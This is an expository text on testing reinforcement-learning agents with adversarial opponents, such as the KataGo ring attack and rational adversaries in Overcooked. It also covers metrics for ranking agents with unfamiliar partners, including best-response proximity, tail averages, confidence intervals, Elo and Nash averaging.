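Unit tests, like the bots in Melting Pot, cover only what somebody has thought of, and Knott and colleagues warn that even a perfect score would not prove an agent robust. They also discarded situations where the right response was unclear, such as when fetching either a dish or an onion would be sensible. This makes the scoring reliable but removes many of the situations in which strangers are likely to follow different conventions.

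### Training an opponent against a frozen agent

An automated search replaces the person's imagination with a second learning agent. The developer freezes the policy $\pi_v$ of the agent under test, which researchers often call the victim, and trains an adversary to make its return as low as possible:

$$\pi_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\pi'} \; U_v(\pi_v, \pi'; M)$$

Because the agent being tested is frozen, it is part of the adversary's environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning can be used to search for the most damaging adversary. The adversary can only make moves that the game allows. In a two-player zero-sum game, the adversary gains whatever the frozen agent loses, so the most damaging opponent is a best response to that agent.

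The victim's exploitability is the amount a best response earns against it, minus what that opponent would earn if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, perfect players break even. The agent that plays rock half the time loses 0.25 a round to an opponent who always plays paper, so its exploitability is 0.25. A search that stops early might find an opponent who plays paper half the time and otherwise picks at random, and who gains only 0.125 a round. A trained adversary's gain is therefore a lower bound on exploitability, and the true figure may be much higher.

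When a game is small enough to solve exactly, researchers can check whether an agent picks a best move. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) does this with exact solvers for Connect Four and Chomp. The paper distinguishes superhuman play from perfect play because an agent can win most of its games and still miss the best move in some positions. Larger games usually require a trained adversary. In one example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an adversary trained against agents that had learned a fighting game with independent PPO succeeded 96% of the time on one side and 91% on the other. Human players also beat agents in that study fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as staying on the defensive and kicking low at the right moment.

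### Superhuman Go programs that lose to a weak player

Early adversarial policies beat simulated robots that performed below human level, so lack of skill might have explained the defeats. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Their attack had three main features:

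1. The adversary began with a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, since its purpose was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.
2. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, instead of assuming that its opponent would play as it did.
3. It started against an early version of KataGo. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a later version or to one that looked further ahead.

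The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this tactic with a fixed rule and trained a new adversary. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo with enough look-ahead to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

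KataGo beats professionals and the adversary beats KataGo, but amateurs beat the adversary, so no single scale of playing strength can describe all three results. Wang and colleagues take such a circle as a sign that the adversary exploits a specific weakness, because an opponent that was simply better at Go would beat the amateurs too. The ring trick also worked against other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

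Self-play made KataGo far stronger than human players, but it did not reach the equilibrium that would have made KataGo safe against every opponent. Its very high win rate came from games against opponents who played reasonable Go, so its developers could infer little from it about opponents who steered the game towards positions that self-play seldom produces.

### Defences that hold only against known attacks

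A person can learn to avoid the ring trick after a short explanation. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether three defences could help a program avoid it too. For the first, KataGo's developer had already added practice games that started from positions typical of the attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. For the third, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's. They then trained new attackers against each defended program. In this table, look-ahead is the number of search steps the defended program takes per move.

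| Defence | New attack | Look-ahead | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Making the program give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | A variant of the ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
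| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | A ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

The practice positions stopped the original adversary from winning any games, so a test with this stored attack would have suggested that the problem was solved. The nine rounds also made the defence look successful, since each defended version quickly learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time. A defence therefore needs testing against attackers trained after it is in place.

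Such attackers took fairly little computing to train. The one that won stones as gifts needed 6% of the computing used to train its victim, and the separately trained ring attacker needed less than 5%. Its win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the program looked further ahead, which shows that the nine rounds did provide some protection. Tseng and colleagues therefore measure robustness partly by how much effort it takes to find a successful attack. They also ask whether the program makes losing mistakes that a person would avoid, and whether more look-ahead fixes the problem.

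Tseng and colleagues used a vision transformer to test one possible explanation. KataGo's network processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, which might cause it to misjudge large rings. The transformer lacks this design but had the same weakness, and lost 2.5% of games even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots may never punish a mistake. They reached this view by ruling out one alternative, and did not compare programs trained with and without self-play.

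### Equal opponents that differ under attack

Two agents can be about equally strong against each other and still differ greatly in exploitability. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (Rubin, 2026) reports an example from a card game designed for AI competitions. The champion program, ByteRL, chooses its moves with a neural network, without looking ahead. Rubin's agent generates many possible sets of hidden cards, tries out plans for its whole turn and picks the plan with the best average result.

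In one setting, Rubin's agent won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL. Rubin then trained an attacker against each program. The attacker trained against ByteRL eventually won 90.1% of its games. Against Rubin's agent, the attacker won only 61.9% when the agent used 16 imagined sets of cards and 69.3% when it used 64, so extra computing did not make the agent harder to exploit.

The two programs are only approximately matched. Rubin's agent knew which cards were in the opponent's deck during the attacks, but not in the even contest. The two programs also use different networks, and Rubin did not attack the new agent with its look-ahead switched off. The experiment shows that a large difference in exploitability can be absent from head-to-head results, but it does not establish how much of that difference comes from looking ahead.

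### Searching for positions instead of opponents

A search can also look for starting positions that lead an agent into mistakes. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, did this with TiZero, a program that had trained for 45 days to control a team in simulated eleven-a-side football. Their method, MADRID, compares TiZero with 51 reference teams, of which 48 are earlier versions of TiZero and three are simple bots supplied with the game. It divides the pitch into 160 areas and keeps one starting position for each combination of ball area and reference team. The search repeats four steps:

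1. It picks a stored position and the reference team that goes with it.
2. It shifts the players and the ball by small random amounts.
3. From the new position, the reference team plays against TiZero, and then TiZero plays against itself. Each match lasts at most 128 time steps and ends at the first goal. The program repeats this four times and averages the results.
4. It stores the new position if the reference team's advantage over TiZero is larger than in the position already stored for that area and team.

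A team's result $V$ is 1 if it scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 otherwise. For a position $\theta$, a reference team $R$ and TiZero $T$, the advantage is

$$V_\theta(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V_\theta(\pi_T, \pi_T)$$

This is an estimate of TiZero's regret. It does not depend on the agent's predictions, unlike the estimate that misled the search for Overcooked kitchens.

From random positions, TiZero did better than the reference teams on average, but in about 90% of the positions the search found, a nominally weaker team did better than TiZero. TiZero made basic errors, such as passing to teammates who were clearly offside, shooting into its own goal and letting slow-moving opponents walk past its defenders.

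These figures do not show how often TiZero makes such mistakes in ordinary matches, because the search can put players in positions that would rarely arise in a match. The search also keeps the highest of many average scores, each based on only four repetitions of a game that involves a lot of chance. Some stored positions may therefore have scored highly by luck, and replaying them many more times would show which weaknesses are real.

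### Why the same search fails with a shared reward

In Overcooked, an adversary can minimize the score by standing where the soup has to be delivered. Knott and colleagues gave this as a reason for writing their tests by hand. When Lauffer and colleagues trained an ordinary adversary in the Cramped Room kitchen, it stood in front of the plate dispenser, and the team scored 0. No partner could have done better, so the result does not identify a flaw that the developer could fix.

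Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage because the adversary lowers a score that it shares.

Self-sabotage can also spoil methods for producing varied test partners. CoMeDi trains partners to score badly with one another, and in Cramped Room its agents scored 220 in self-play and 2 in cross-play. The agents were blocking the plate dispenser whenever they met an unfamiliar partner, so the gap is not strong evidence of incompatible conventions. CoMeDi tries to prevent such sabotage by making games with familiar and unfamiliar partners look alike during training, but this was not enough.

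One way to avoid sabotage is to leave the team unchanged and search for difficult starting positions. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, choose these positions using the agents' predictions of return. Agents with a shared reward should predict about the same return from the same position. If one predicts 100 and its partner predicts 20, at least one is wrong, and they may be planning for different outcomes. The method runs a test only when the gap exceeds a threshold, which avoids playing out positions less likely to reveal a failure.

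Gross and colleagues tested this method in four environments, and in most settings it found more low-scoring episodes than random testing or an evolutionary search. A low score does not prove that coordination failed, because one agent may just have played badly. The method also cannot reveal a convention that only the tested agents share. If two agents both expect to pass on the right, their predictions will agree, even though either would collide with a stranger who passes on the left.

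### Requiring the adversary to be rational for somebody

To find such a stranger, the search has to change the partner but exclude saboteurs. Lauffer and colleagues explain their solution with a small game in which both players receive the same payoff:

| | Adversary plays C | Adversary plays D | Adversary plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested agent plays A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Tested agent plays B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

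An ordinary adversary always plays E, which gives the tested agent −1 whatever it does. Every policy then has the same worst case, so the agent has no incentive to switch.

Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the adversary to be a best response to at least one policy that a partner could follow:

$$\min_{\pi_{\text{adv}}} U(\pi_v, \pi_{\text{adv}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_{\text{adv}} \in BR(\pi') \text{ for some } \pi'$$

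C is the best response to a partner who plays A, and D is the best response to one who plays B. E is never a best response, because C and D both score higher against any partner. If the tested agent always plays A, the worst partner still allowed plays D, and the score is 0. This result is useful to the developer because the agent would do better with that partner by playing B more often.

Suppose the tested agent plays A with probability $p$. It scores $p$ on average with a partner who plays C and $1-p$ with one who plays D. Its worst-case score is the smaller of the two, which is highest at $p = 0.5$. The agent can choose A or B with equal probability to guarantee an average of 0.5 with any partner that meets the requirement.

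This guarantee lowers the payoff with some partners. A partner who always plays C would earn 1 with an agent that always plays A, but earns only 0.5 with the agent that mixes. In a longer game, an agent could avoid much of this loss by watching its partner and then matching what it does.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the requirement changes nothing, because the most damaging opponent is already a best response to the victim. It can also fail to rule out a harmful partner when the players' interests only partly conflict. In Chicken, insisting on going first is the best response to a player who gives way. Adversaries insisted on going first whether or not they were trained with the requirement, and the agents that trained with them learned to give way.

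### How a manipulator shapes the adversary

No one can check every possible partner to see whether an adversary's policy is a best response to one of them. Lauffer and colleagues instead train a third agent, the manipulator, which plays with the adversary in a separate copy of the game. The adversary learns to earn as much as it can with the manipulator, while the manipulator learns to behave so that this training makes the adversary a bad partner for the tested agent. Each update has four steps:

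1. The program makes a temporary copy of the adversary and trains it with the manipulator for one or more steps, always towards a higher shared reward.
2. It pairs the updated copy with the tested agent and records the tested agent's score.
3. It works out how a small change in the manipulator's behaviour would have altered the copy's learning, and through it that score. It then changes the manipulator in the direction that lowers the score.
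4. The real adversary takes one training step with the changed manipulator, again towards a higher shared reward.

In the small game, the manipulator can learn to play B. The adversary then learns D to match it, and D gives the lowest score with a tested agent that plays A. The adversary never receives a reward for doing damage. The researchers discard the manipulator after training.

The adversary also practises briefly with the tested agent, trying to cooperate. Without this practice, the manipulator could win by preventing the adversary from ever seeing behaviour like the tested agent's, so that the two failed together through inexperience. Too much practice, however, would remove the manipulator's influence. The method also needs large amounts of data to estimate how one agent's behaviour affects another's learning.

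In Cramped Room, an agent trained in self-play scored 240 with its usual partner and 4.6 with the adversary that the new method found. The agent's strategy relied on both cooks circling each other clockwise, but the adversary went anticlockwise. Each waited for the other to get out of the way, and work almost stopped. Unlike the cook at the plate dispenser, this adversary would do well with a partner that also circled anticlockwise.

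Cross-play between self-play agents can easily miss this weakness. Lauffer and colleagues found that such agents often settled on the same strategy in Cramped Room and worked well together, but they adapted very poorly to strategies from other training methods.

The conflict over direction is also avoidable. When Lauffer and colleagues trained pairs of agents to be as incompatible as they could without sabotage, the agents still scored 240 with each other in this kitchen. A good agent can work with a partner moving in either direction and lose nothing, so the self-play agent failed because it was rigid.

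### Two attacks, two verdicts

The next experiment used a game in which two agents collect red or green coins and then meet. They earn 1 point if the coins they show match, and nothing otherwise. Neither can see where the other is, which makes it hard to adapt to the other's choices.

Lauffer and colleagues tried three attacks on agents trained in different ways. The plain attack minimizes the score without restriction, while the rational attack adds the manipulator. The regret attack also has a manipulator, but it looks for a partner with whom a helper agent $\pi_h$ does well and the tested agent does badly:

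$$\max_{\pi_{\text{adv}}} \left[ U(\pi_h, \pi_{\text{adv}}) - U(\pi_v, \pi_{\text{adv}}) \right]$$

The helper learns at the same time, so it shows what a better-prepared agent could achieve with that partner.

| How the tested agent trained | Score at the end of training | Plain attack | Rational attack | Regret attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| With another policy, each pushed to be incompatible with the other | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
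| With a rational adversary that maximizes regret | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| With a rational adversary that minimizes the score | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

As expected, the plain attack reduced every score to 0, because the adversary did not collect coins. The rational attack barely affected the self-play agent, but the regret attack cut its score from 0.98 to 0.16. Testing with only the rational attack would have made the agent look safe.

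Agents trained with a rational adversary withstood the regret attack much better, keeping scores of 0.84 and 0.72. When Lauffer and colleagues trained agents in the same three ways without the rationality requirement, the agents learned little or nothing. One scored 0.13 at the end of training and the others scored 0.

Pushing two policies to be incompatible did not protect them here, although in Overcooked it had produced agents that worked well with many partners. This is possibly because such agents rely on observing what their partner does. In the ordinary version of the coin game, when two of them picked up different colours, one fetched a matching coin. They could not do this when their partners were hidden.

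### Is every rational partner a plausible one?

Requiring a partner to be a best response to some policy $\pi'$ does not ensure that it resembles anyone the agent is likely to meet. The anticlockwise cook is easy to imagine, but $\pi'$ can be arbitrarily strange, so the requirement also admits partners whose behaviour makes sense only when paired with a policy that nobody would follow.

The requirement also has two loopholes that follow from the definition of a best response. If one cook permanently blocks the only place to deliver soup, the team scores 0 whatever the other cook does. Every policy is then a best response to the blocking cook, including standing in front of the plate dispenser. The requirement excludes action E in the small game only because E is worse than the alternatives with every partner.

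The other loophole is that a best response can include sabotage in situations that never arise. For example, a cook might work perfectly if the partner's first move is a step to the left, and otherwise block the dispenser. This cook is a best response to a suitable partner who always steps left first, because the sabotage is never triggered, but it would still sabotage anyone who starts differently.

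The regret attack closes the first loophole, since a partner who lets nobody score produces no regret, but it leaves the second open because the helper could learn the secret first step. The training procedure may avoid both, as the adversary learns from reward and practises cooperating with the tested agent. But Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that their algorithm always produces rational partners, so a tester should check what an adversary does before treating a low score as evidence of a weakness in the tested agent.

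The search can also miss plausible partners. Its adversaries learn to score well with at least one partner, so they are unlikely to behave like a beginner or someone who has left the keyboard. Knott and colleagues' tests with idle and random partners therefore remain useful. If a deployed agent might meet real saboteurs, the developer also needs the plain attack and a measure other than the team's score, such as whether the agent notices the sabotage and limits the harm.

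### What a failed search proves

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, because anyone can replay the games, but a failed attack may only mean that the search was poor. The self-play agent, for example, scored 0.96 under one attack and 0.16 under another. The agent in the last row of the table scored 0.65 with the adversary it had trained with, but 0.88 and 0.72 under the two new attacks, so those attacks apparently failed to find a partner as damaging as one it had already met.

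During the nine rounds of attack and defence in the Go experiments, three attackers did relatively badly against the versions of KataGo they were trained to beat. The ninth attacker, which trained for longer, beat all of these versions, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three earlier searches had got stuck. Without the ninth attacker, these versions might have seemed more robust than the others.

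Before searching a new agent for weaknesses, a tester can run the same search on an agent with a known weakness similar to the one being sought. If the search misses that weakness, its failure on the new agent means very little. If it finds the weakness reliably, a later failure is some evidence of safety, but only against attacks of that kind that use a similar amount of computing. The tester should therefore report which attacks failed, how many times each one ran and how long it trained.

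## Measuring the loss and ranking the agents

Suppose a cook delivers twelve soups with its training partner and only one with a stranger. The cook may have relied on a private convention, or the stranger may be so slow that no cook could have delivered more than two. The raw drop is the same in both cases, so a tester has to find out how much was possible with the new partner or in the new kitchen before attributing the drop to the learned rule.

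### Separating the agent's failure from the partner's limits

In this invented example, an agent scores 240 in self-play. A tester pairs it with three new partners and also trains a best response to each.

| | Partner 1 | Partner 2 | Partner 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's score | 200 | 120 | 10 | 110 |
| Best response's score | 220 | 200 | 40 | 153 |
| Absolute loss (240 minus the agent's score) | 40 | 120 | 230 | 130 |
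| Regret (best response's score minus the agent's) | 20 | 80 | 30 | 43 |
| Share of the self-play score retained | 83% | 50% | 4% | 46% |
| Share of the best response's score | 91% | 60% | 25% | 59% |

If $U_0$ is the self-play score, $U_j$ the score with partner $j$ and $U_j^*$ the best response's score with that partner, the absolute loss has two parts:

$$U_0 - U_j = \underbrace{(U_0 - U_j^*)}_{\text{less is possible}} + \underbrace{(U_j^* - U_j)}_{\text{regret}}$$

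The agent loses 230 points with partner 3, but no agent could have earned 200 of them, so better preparation could recover at most 30. It loses only 120 points with partner 2, but a better-prepared agent would have earned 80 of them. A developer looking for the largest gain should therefore start with partner 2, even though the agent already earns a larger share of the highest achievable score there than with partner 3.

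| Measure | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute loss | 130 points | How much less does the team earn than in training? |
| Average share retained | 46% | What fraction of its training score does the agent keep? |
| Average regret | 43 points | How much more could the best agent for each partner earn? |
| Average share of the attainable score | 59% | How close does the agent come to the best possible result? |
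| Lowest share of the attainable score | 25% | How far short does it fall with its worst partner? |

The gap between self-play and cross-play is an absolute loss, so it mixes the two parts. A very capable partner can also hide a failure. If the agent scored 240 both in self-play and with a partner to whom the best response earns 400, its absolute loss would be zero, even though it would be getting only 60% of what was possible.

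*ZSC-Eval* therefore divides each score by the best response's score, a measure it calls Best Response Proximity:

$$\text{BR-Prox}(\pi) = \underset{j}{\text{Aggr}} \; \frac{U(\pi, \pi_j)}{U(\widehat{BR}(\pi_j), \pi_j)}$$

The hat marks a best response approximated by training, and Aggr is any method of combining the results, such as an average. In a football task with three attackers, agents trained by self-play scored 0.20 on this measure, while six methods designed for unfamiliar partners scored between 0.66 and 0.81. In Overcooked, these methods were further from the best response, by the same measure, with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones.

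The result also depends on whether the shares are averaged or the totals are divided. Averaging the three shares in the example counts every partner equally and gives 59%. Dividing the agent's total of 330 by the best responses' total of 460 weights partners by their best-response scores and gives 72%. Averaging suits a company that wants to serve each partner about equally well, while dividing the totals suits one that cares about total output.

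### Choosing the floor and the ceiling

Dividing by the best response's score sets the ceiling at that score and the floor at zero. But zero may not be the right floor, since a partner can earn points without any help. Suppose that an agent moving at random would score 0, 20 and 8 with the three partners. The tester can subtract this floor $F_j$ from both scores:

$$\text{scaled score} = \frac{U_j - F_j}{U_j^* - F_j}$$

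The results are now 91%, 56% and 6%. Most of the agent's 10 points with partner 3, a quarter of what was possible, needed no skill. A floor is also necessary when returns can be negative, or when the game's designer chose the zero point arbitrarily. Adding 100 points to every score would raise the unscaled share with partner 3 from 25% to 79% without changing anyone's behaviour.

Melting Pot scales scores so that the worst agent in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. *SACHI* (2026), which presents a method for coordinating teams, does the same but leaves its own method out when setting the 0 and 1, so that method can score above 1. Such scores change with the list of competitors. If the competitors earn between 50 and 100, an agent that earns 60 scores 0.2, but adding a competitor that earns 0 raises that agent's score to 0.6.

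The ceiling is hard to estimate. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for testing agents with unfamiliar teammates, trains one agent with each test teammate for ten million steps. It then tests every agent with every teammate and records the highest score for each teammate. For a few simple teammates, programmers could write an optimal partner instead. Even so, agents trained with varied partners sometimes beat the estimated ceilings. The researchers think practice with many partners taught these agents skills that are hard to learn with one difficult teammate. Before comparing methods, they raised the ceilings to the best scores seen.

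In the invented example, such a correction could double the ceiling with partner 3 to 80. The agent's share with that partner would fall from 25% to 12.5%, and its average share from 59% to 54%, even though its play had not changed. Published shares are therefore comparable only if they use the same ceilings. Luck can also inflate the highest score, as with the stored football positions, so researchers need to replay the best pairing.

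Longer training does not necessarily reveal a ceiling that is too low. *ROTATE* (2025), a method that keeps creating partners to expose an agent's current weaknesses, needs best responses to measure regret. As a check, its developers trained new best responses for five partners in each of two games, with twice the training, and found almost the same scores. But each new one had also trained with a single partner, so they may share the weakness that *JaxAHT* found.

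### Averages, medians and worst cases

A single average can conceal the failures that a test of unfamiliar partners should expose. Here are two invented agents' shares of the attainable score with eight partners:

| | Eight shares | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Lowest | Mean of the lowest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 0, 0, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
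| Agent Y | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The median is the middle value, or the mean of the two middle values when the number of values is even. The interquartile mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. Agent X is ahead on both measures, although it fails completely with two of its eight partners.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommended the interquartile mean for combining scores from training runs across many tasks, such as Atari video games. One very high score can dominate the mean, and the median can stay the same even if an agent scores zero on nearly half the tasks. In their study of 26 Atari games, reliable comparisons using the median took about 50 to 100 runs per game, while the interquartile mean was much less uncertain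 with the same number of runs.

*ZSC-Eval* uses the interquartile mean to combine results from different partners. This is harder to justify, because a very low score with one partner may be the failure that the test was meant to find, while a very low score on one run may be bad luck. The interquartile mean can also hide real failures when it combines training runs. *SUN* (2026), a study of how agents explore mazes, reports a method that ranked second by the interquartile mean and fifth by the median of the task averages. The method had collapsed on some runs in the two hardest mazes, and the interquartile mean discarded those runs.

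A performance profile shows the fraction of scores above each threshold instead of a single summary number. Agent X scores above 0.65 with five of its eight partners, while agent Y does so with only two. But agent Y scores above 0.4 with all eight, while agent X does so with only six. The two profiles cross, so which agent is better depends on what score the user needs with each partner.

For tasks where safety matters, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends reporting the worst case and a tail average. If $L$ is a cost and $q_\rho$ is the level that separates the highest costs from the rest, the tail average is

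$$\text{CVaR}_\rho(L) = \mathbb{E}\left[L \mid L \geq q_\rho(L)\right]$$

If the loss is the shortfall from a perfect score of 1, the average loss over the worst quarter of partners is 1 for agent X and 0.5 for agent Y. This tail average depends less on one unusual partner than the worst-case loss does.

Worst cases can also concern either scores or regret. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, trained policies for a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma with one of three aims. In each round, mutual cooperation paid 4 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector got 5 and the other player 0. The results with the training partners were:

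| Training aim | Average score | Lowest score | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |
| Highest worst-case score | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |

The policy trained for the best worst-case score mostly defects. Defecting earns 1 point a round against a constant defector. But two copies that defect throughout earn 3 each instead of 12, which matches the highest regret of 9. Villin and colleagues consider the worst-case score suitable when a result must never fall below some level, as in surgery. Regret suits cases where the agent should not miss large available gains.

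They then tested the policies with 512 new partners that behaved similarly to the training partners. The policy with the highest training average scored 8.07 on average with these partners, behind the mostly defecting policy at 8.34. The winners of the other two rankings did not change. A policy can therefore lose its lead in average score after only a moderate change in the mix of partners.

### What a confidence interval covers

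Most of these figures come from a few training runs, so they need confidence intervals. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the stratified bootstrap. For each task, a program randomly draws as many runs as there were originally, and the same run can be drawn more than once. It then calculates the combined score across tasks and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these scores gives the confidence interval. In their tests, this worked well with ten runs per task, but the intervals were too narrow with three.

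*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons, because it does not assume a particular distribution of scores. But the bootstrap generally needs more data than a Student's t interval, the standard formula for averages from small samples, and the t interval is a better choice when its assumptions hold. Pairings that share a training run are not independent, whichever method is used.

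If the program redraws training runs but keeps the same partners, the interval shows how much the score might change if the researchers trained the agent again, but not how the agent would do with other partners. To estimate that, the program must also redraw partners, and the partners must be a fair sample of those the agent will meet. Three partners, as in the first example, give little information about others, and no statistical method can make up for that.

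In the football results from *ZSC-Eval*, for example, self-play's interval, from 0.14 to 0.24, lies far below all the others, so its last place is clear. The top five methods scored between 0.75 and 0.81, with widely overlapping intervals, so their order is uncertain. An interval for the difference between two methods would test more directly whether they differ. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest estimating the probability that one method beats another on a randomly chosen task, although this doesn't measure the size of the difference.

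Unequal tuning also causes errors, and more training runs do not remove them. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that the apparent best algorithm depends on the metric, the data and the effort spent choosing training settings. *JaxAHT* tried 140 combinations of settings per task for most methods and chose among them using teammates that appeared in neither training nor the final test. No method was best on every task. Two older methods, fictitious co-play and TrajeDi, did surprisingly well compared with newer methods designed to overcome their weaknesses, perhaps because earlier comparisons controlled the amount of training less strictly.

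### The choice of partners is a hidden weighting

An average over test partners gives each of them a weight, even if nobody chose the weights. Suppose a tester uses eight nearly identical self-play agents and one imitation of a person. An agent that scores 0.9 with each of the eight and 0.1 with the imitation averages 0.81. Averaging first within each type and then across the two types gives 0.5. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses this two-step method for video games, so that a game with many modified versions does not count more than a game with few.

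The weighting can reverse a ranking. *ZSC-Eval* ranked five training methods in the Overcooked kitchen Counter Circuit with four kinds of test partner:

| Test partners | HSP | FCP | MEP | COLE | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| *ZSC-Eval*'s own selection | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Imitations of people | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Agents trained by self-play | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

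COLE, which trains an agent with a growing population of partners, ranked first when paired with self-play agents but fourth when paired with people. *JaxAHT* found that COLE did best with teammates trained by ordinary independent learning, which suggests that its training partners resembled them. A test pool with many such teammates therefore favours COLE, which likely explains the difference in rank.

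*ZSC-Eval* tries to balance its pool by choosing partners that require different responses. It trains many candidates, each with a reward for certain events, such as placing onions in a pot, and trains a best response to each candidate. It then counts how often each event occurs in the best response's play, giving a list $\theta_i$ for candidate $i$, and looks for a set of candidates that makes the determinant of the matrix $K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j$ large. For two candidates, with each list scaled to length 1, this determinant is $1 - c^2$, where $c$ measures how similar the best responses are. The determinant is 0 if the best responses behave alike and 1 if they have nothing in common.

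Comparing the best responses to partners, rather than the partners themselves, avoids some redundant tests. Two partners may fetch onions by different routes, but both need someone to serve the soup, so testing with both adds little. The ranking with the selected partners matched the ranking with people exactly, but only for five methods in one kitchen. In a second kitchen, two methods swapped places. A person also has to choose which events count.

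Equal weights for different skills are not always right. If nine in ten future partners will be self-play agents, a test should give those agents nine tenths of the weight. When nobody knows the future mix, researchers can report results for several weightings, as *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) recommends for benchmark tasks. If one agent leads under all of them, the choice of weights matters little.

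### Elo ratings and their dependence on the pool

When agents compete directly, the opponents are the test, so the pool of competitors affects every result. The best-known way to turn wins and losses into a ranking is the Elo system, which Arpad Elo developed for chess. Each player has a rating $r$, and the predicted probability that player $i$ beats player $j$ is

$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

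A lead of 200 points means a predicted win rate of 76%. After each game, the rating changes in proportion to the surprise:

$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + \eta\,(S_{ij} - \hat{p}_{ij})$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $\eta$ is often 16 or 32. With $\eta = 32$, an agent rated 200 points above its opponent gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that Elo is also widely used to rank language models.

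Elo's formula assumes that strength lies on a single scale. Suppose instead that A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A. Each wins half its games, so all three get the same rating. Now a copy of A joins, and A and its copy each win half their games against each other. Every player meets the other three equally often:

| | Against A | Against the copy of A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
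|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1/3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 2/3 |

No player's skill has changed, but C now beats two opponents and B has two it cannot beat. Elo ratings settle where each player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. This places C about 92 points above A, and B about 92 points below A. With these ratings, the Elo formula predicts that C will win 74% of its games against B, although B wins all of them.

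Cycles occur among real programs. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) examined two versions of the Go program AlphaGo and an older program, Zen. The version with a value network, which estimates who is winning, beat the version with a policy network, which suggests moves, in 70% of games. The policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues got all three right by giving each program two extra numbers that describe its place in a cycle. Ranking the programs still requires a way to reduce several numbers to one.

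### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed Nash averaging, a rating that does not change when copies of an agent join. It treats the table of results as a game between two imaginary managers. Each manager chooses what share of the time to send each agent, and wins when that agent beats the other manager's. Nash averaging finds an equilibrium of this game and rates each agent by its average result against the equilibrium mixture of agents. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one that spreads the shares most evenly. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) includes a proof that exactly one equilibrium meets this condition.

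In the cycle of A, B and C, each agent gets a share of one third and a rating of 0. When the copy joins, A and the copy get one sixth each, B and C keep their thirds, and every rating is still 0. Adding weak agents doesn't matter either, because a manager has no reason to use them. If one agent beats all the others, it gets the whole share, and the ratings measure how the others do against it.

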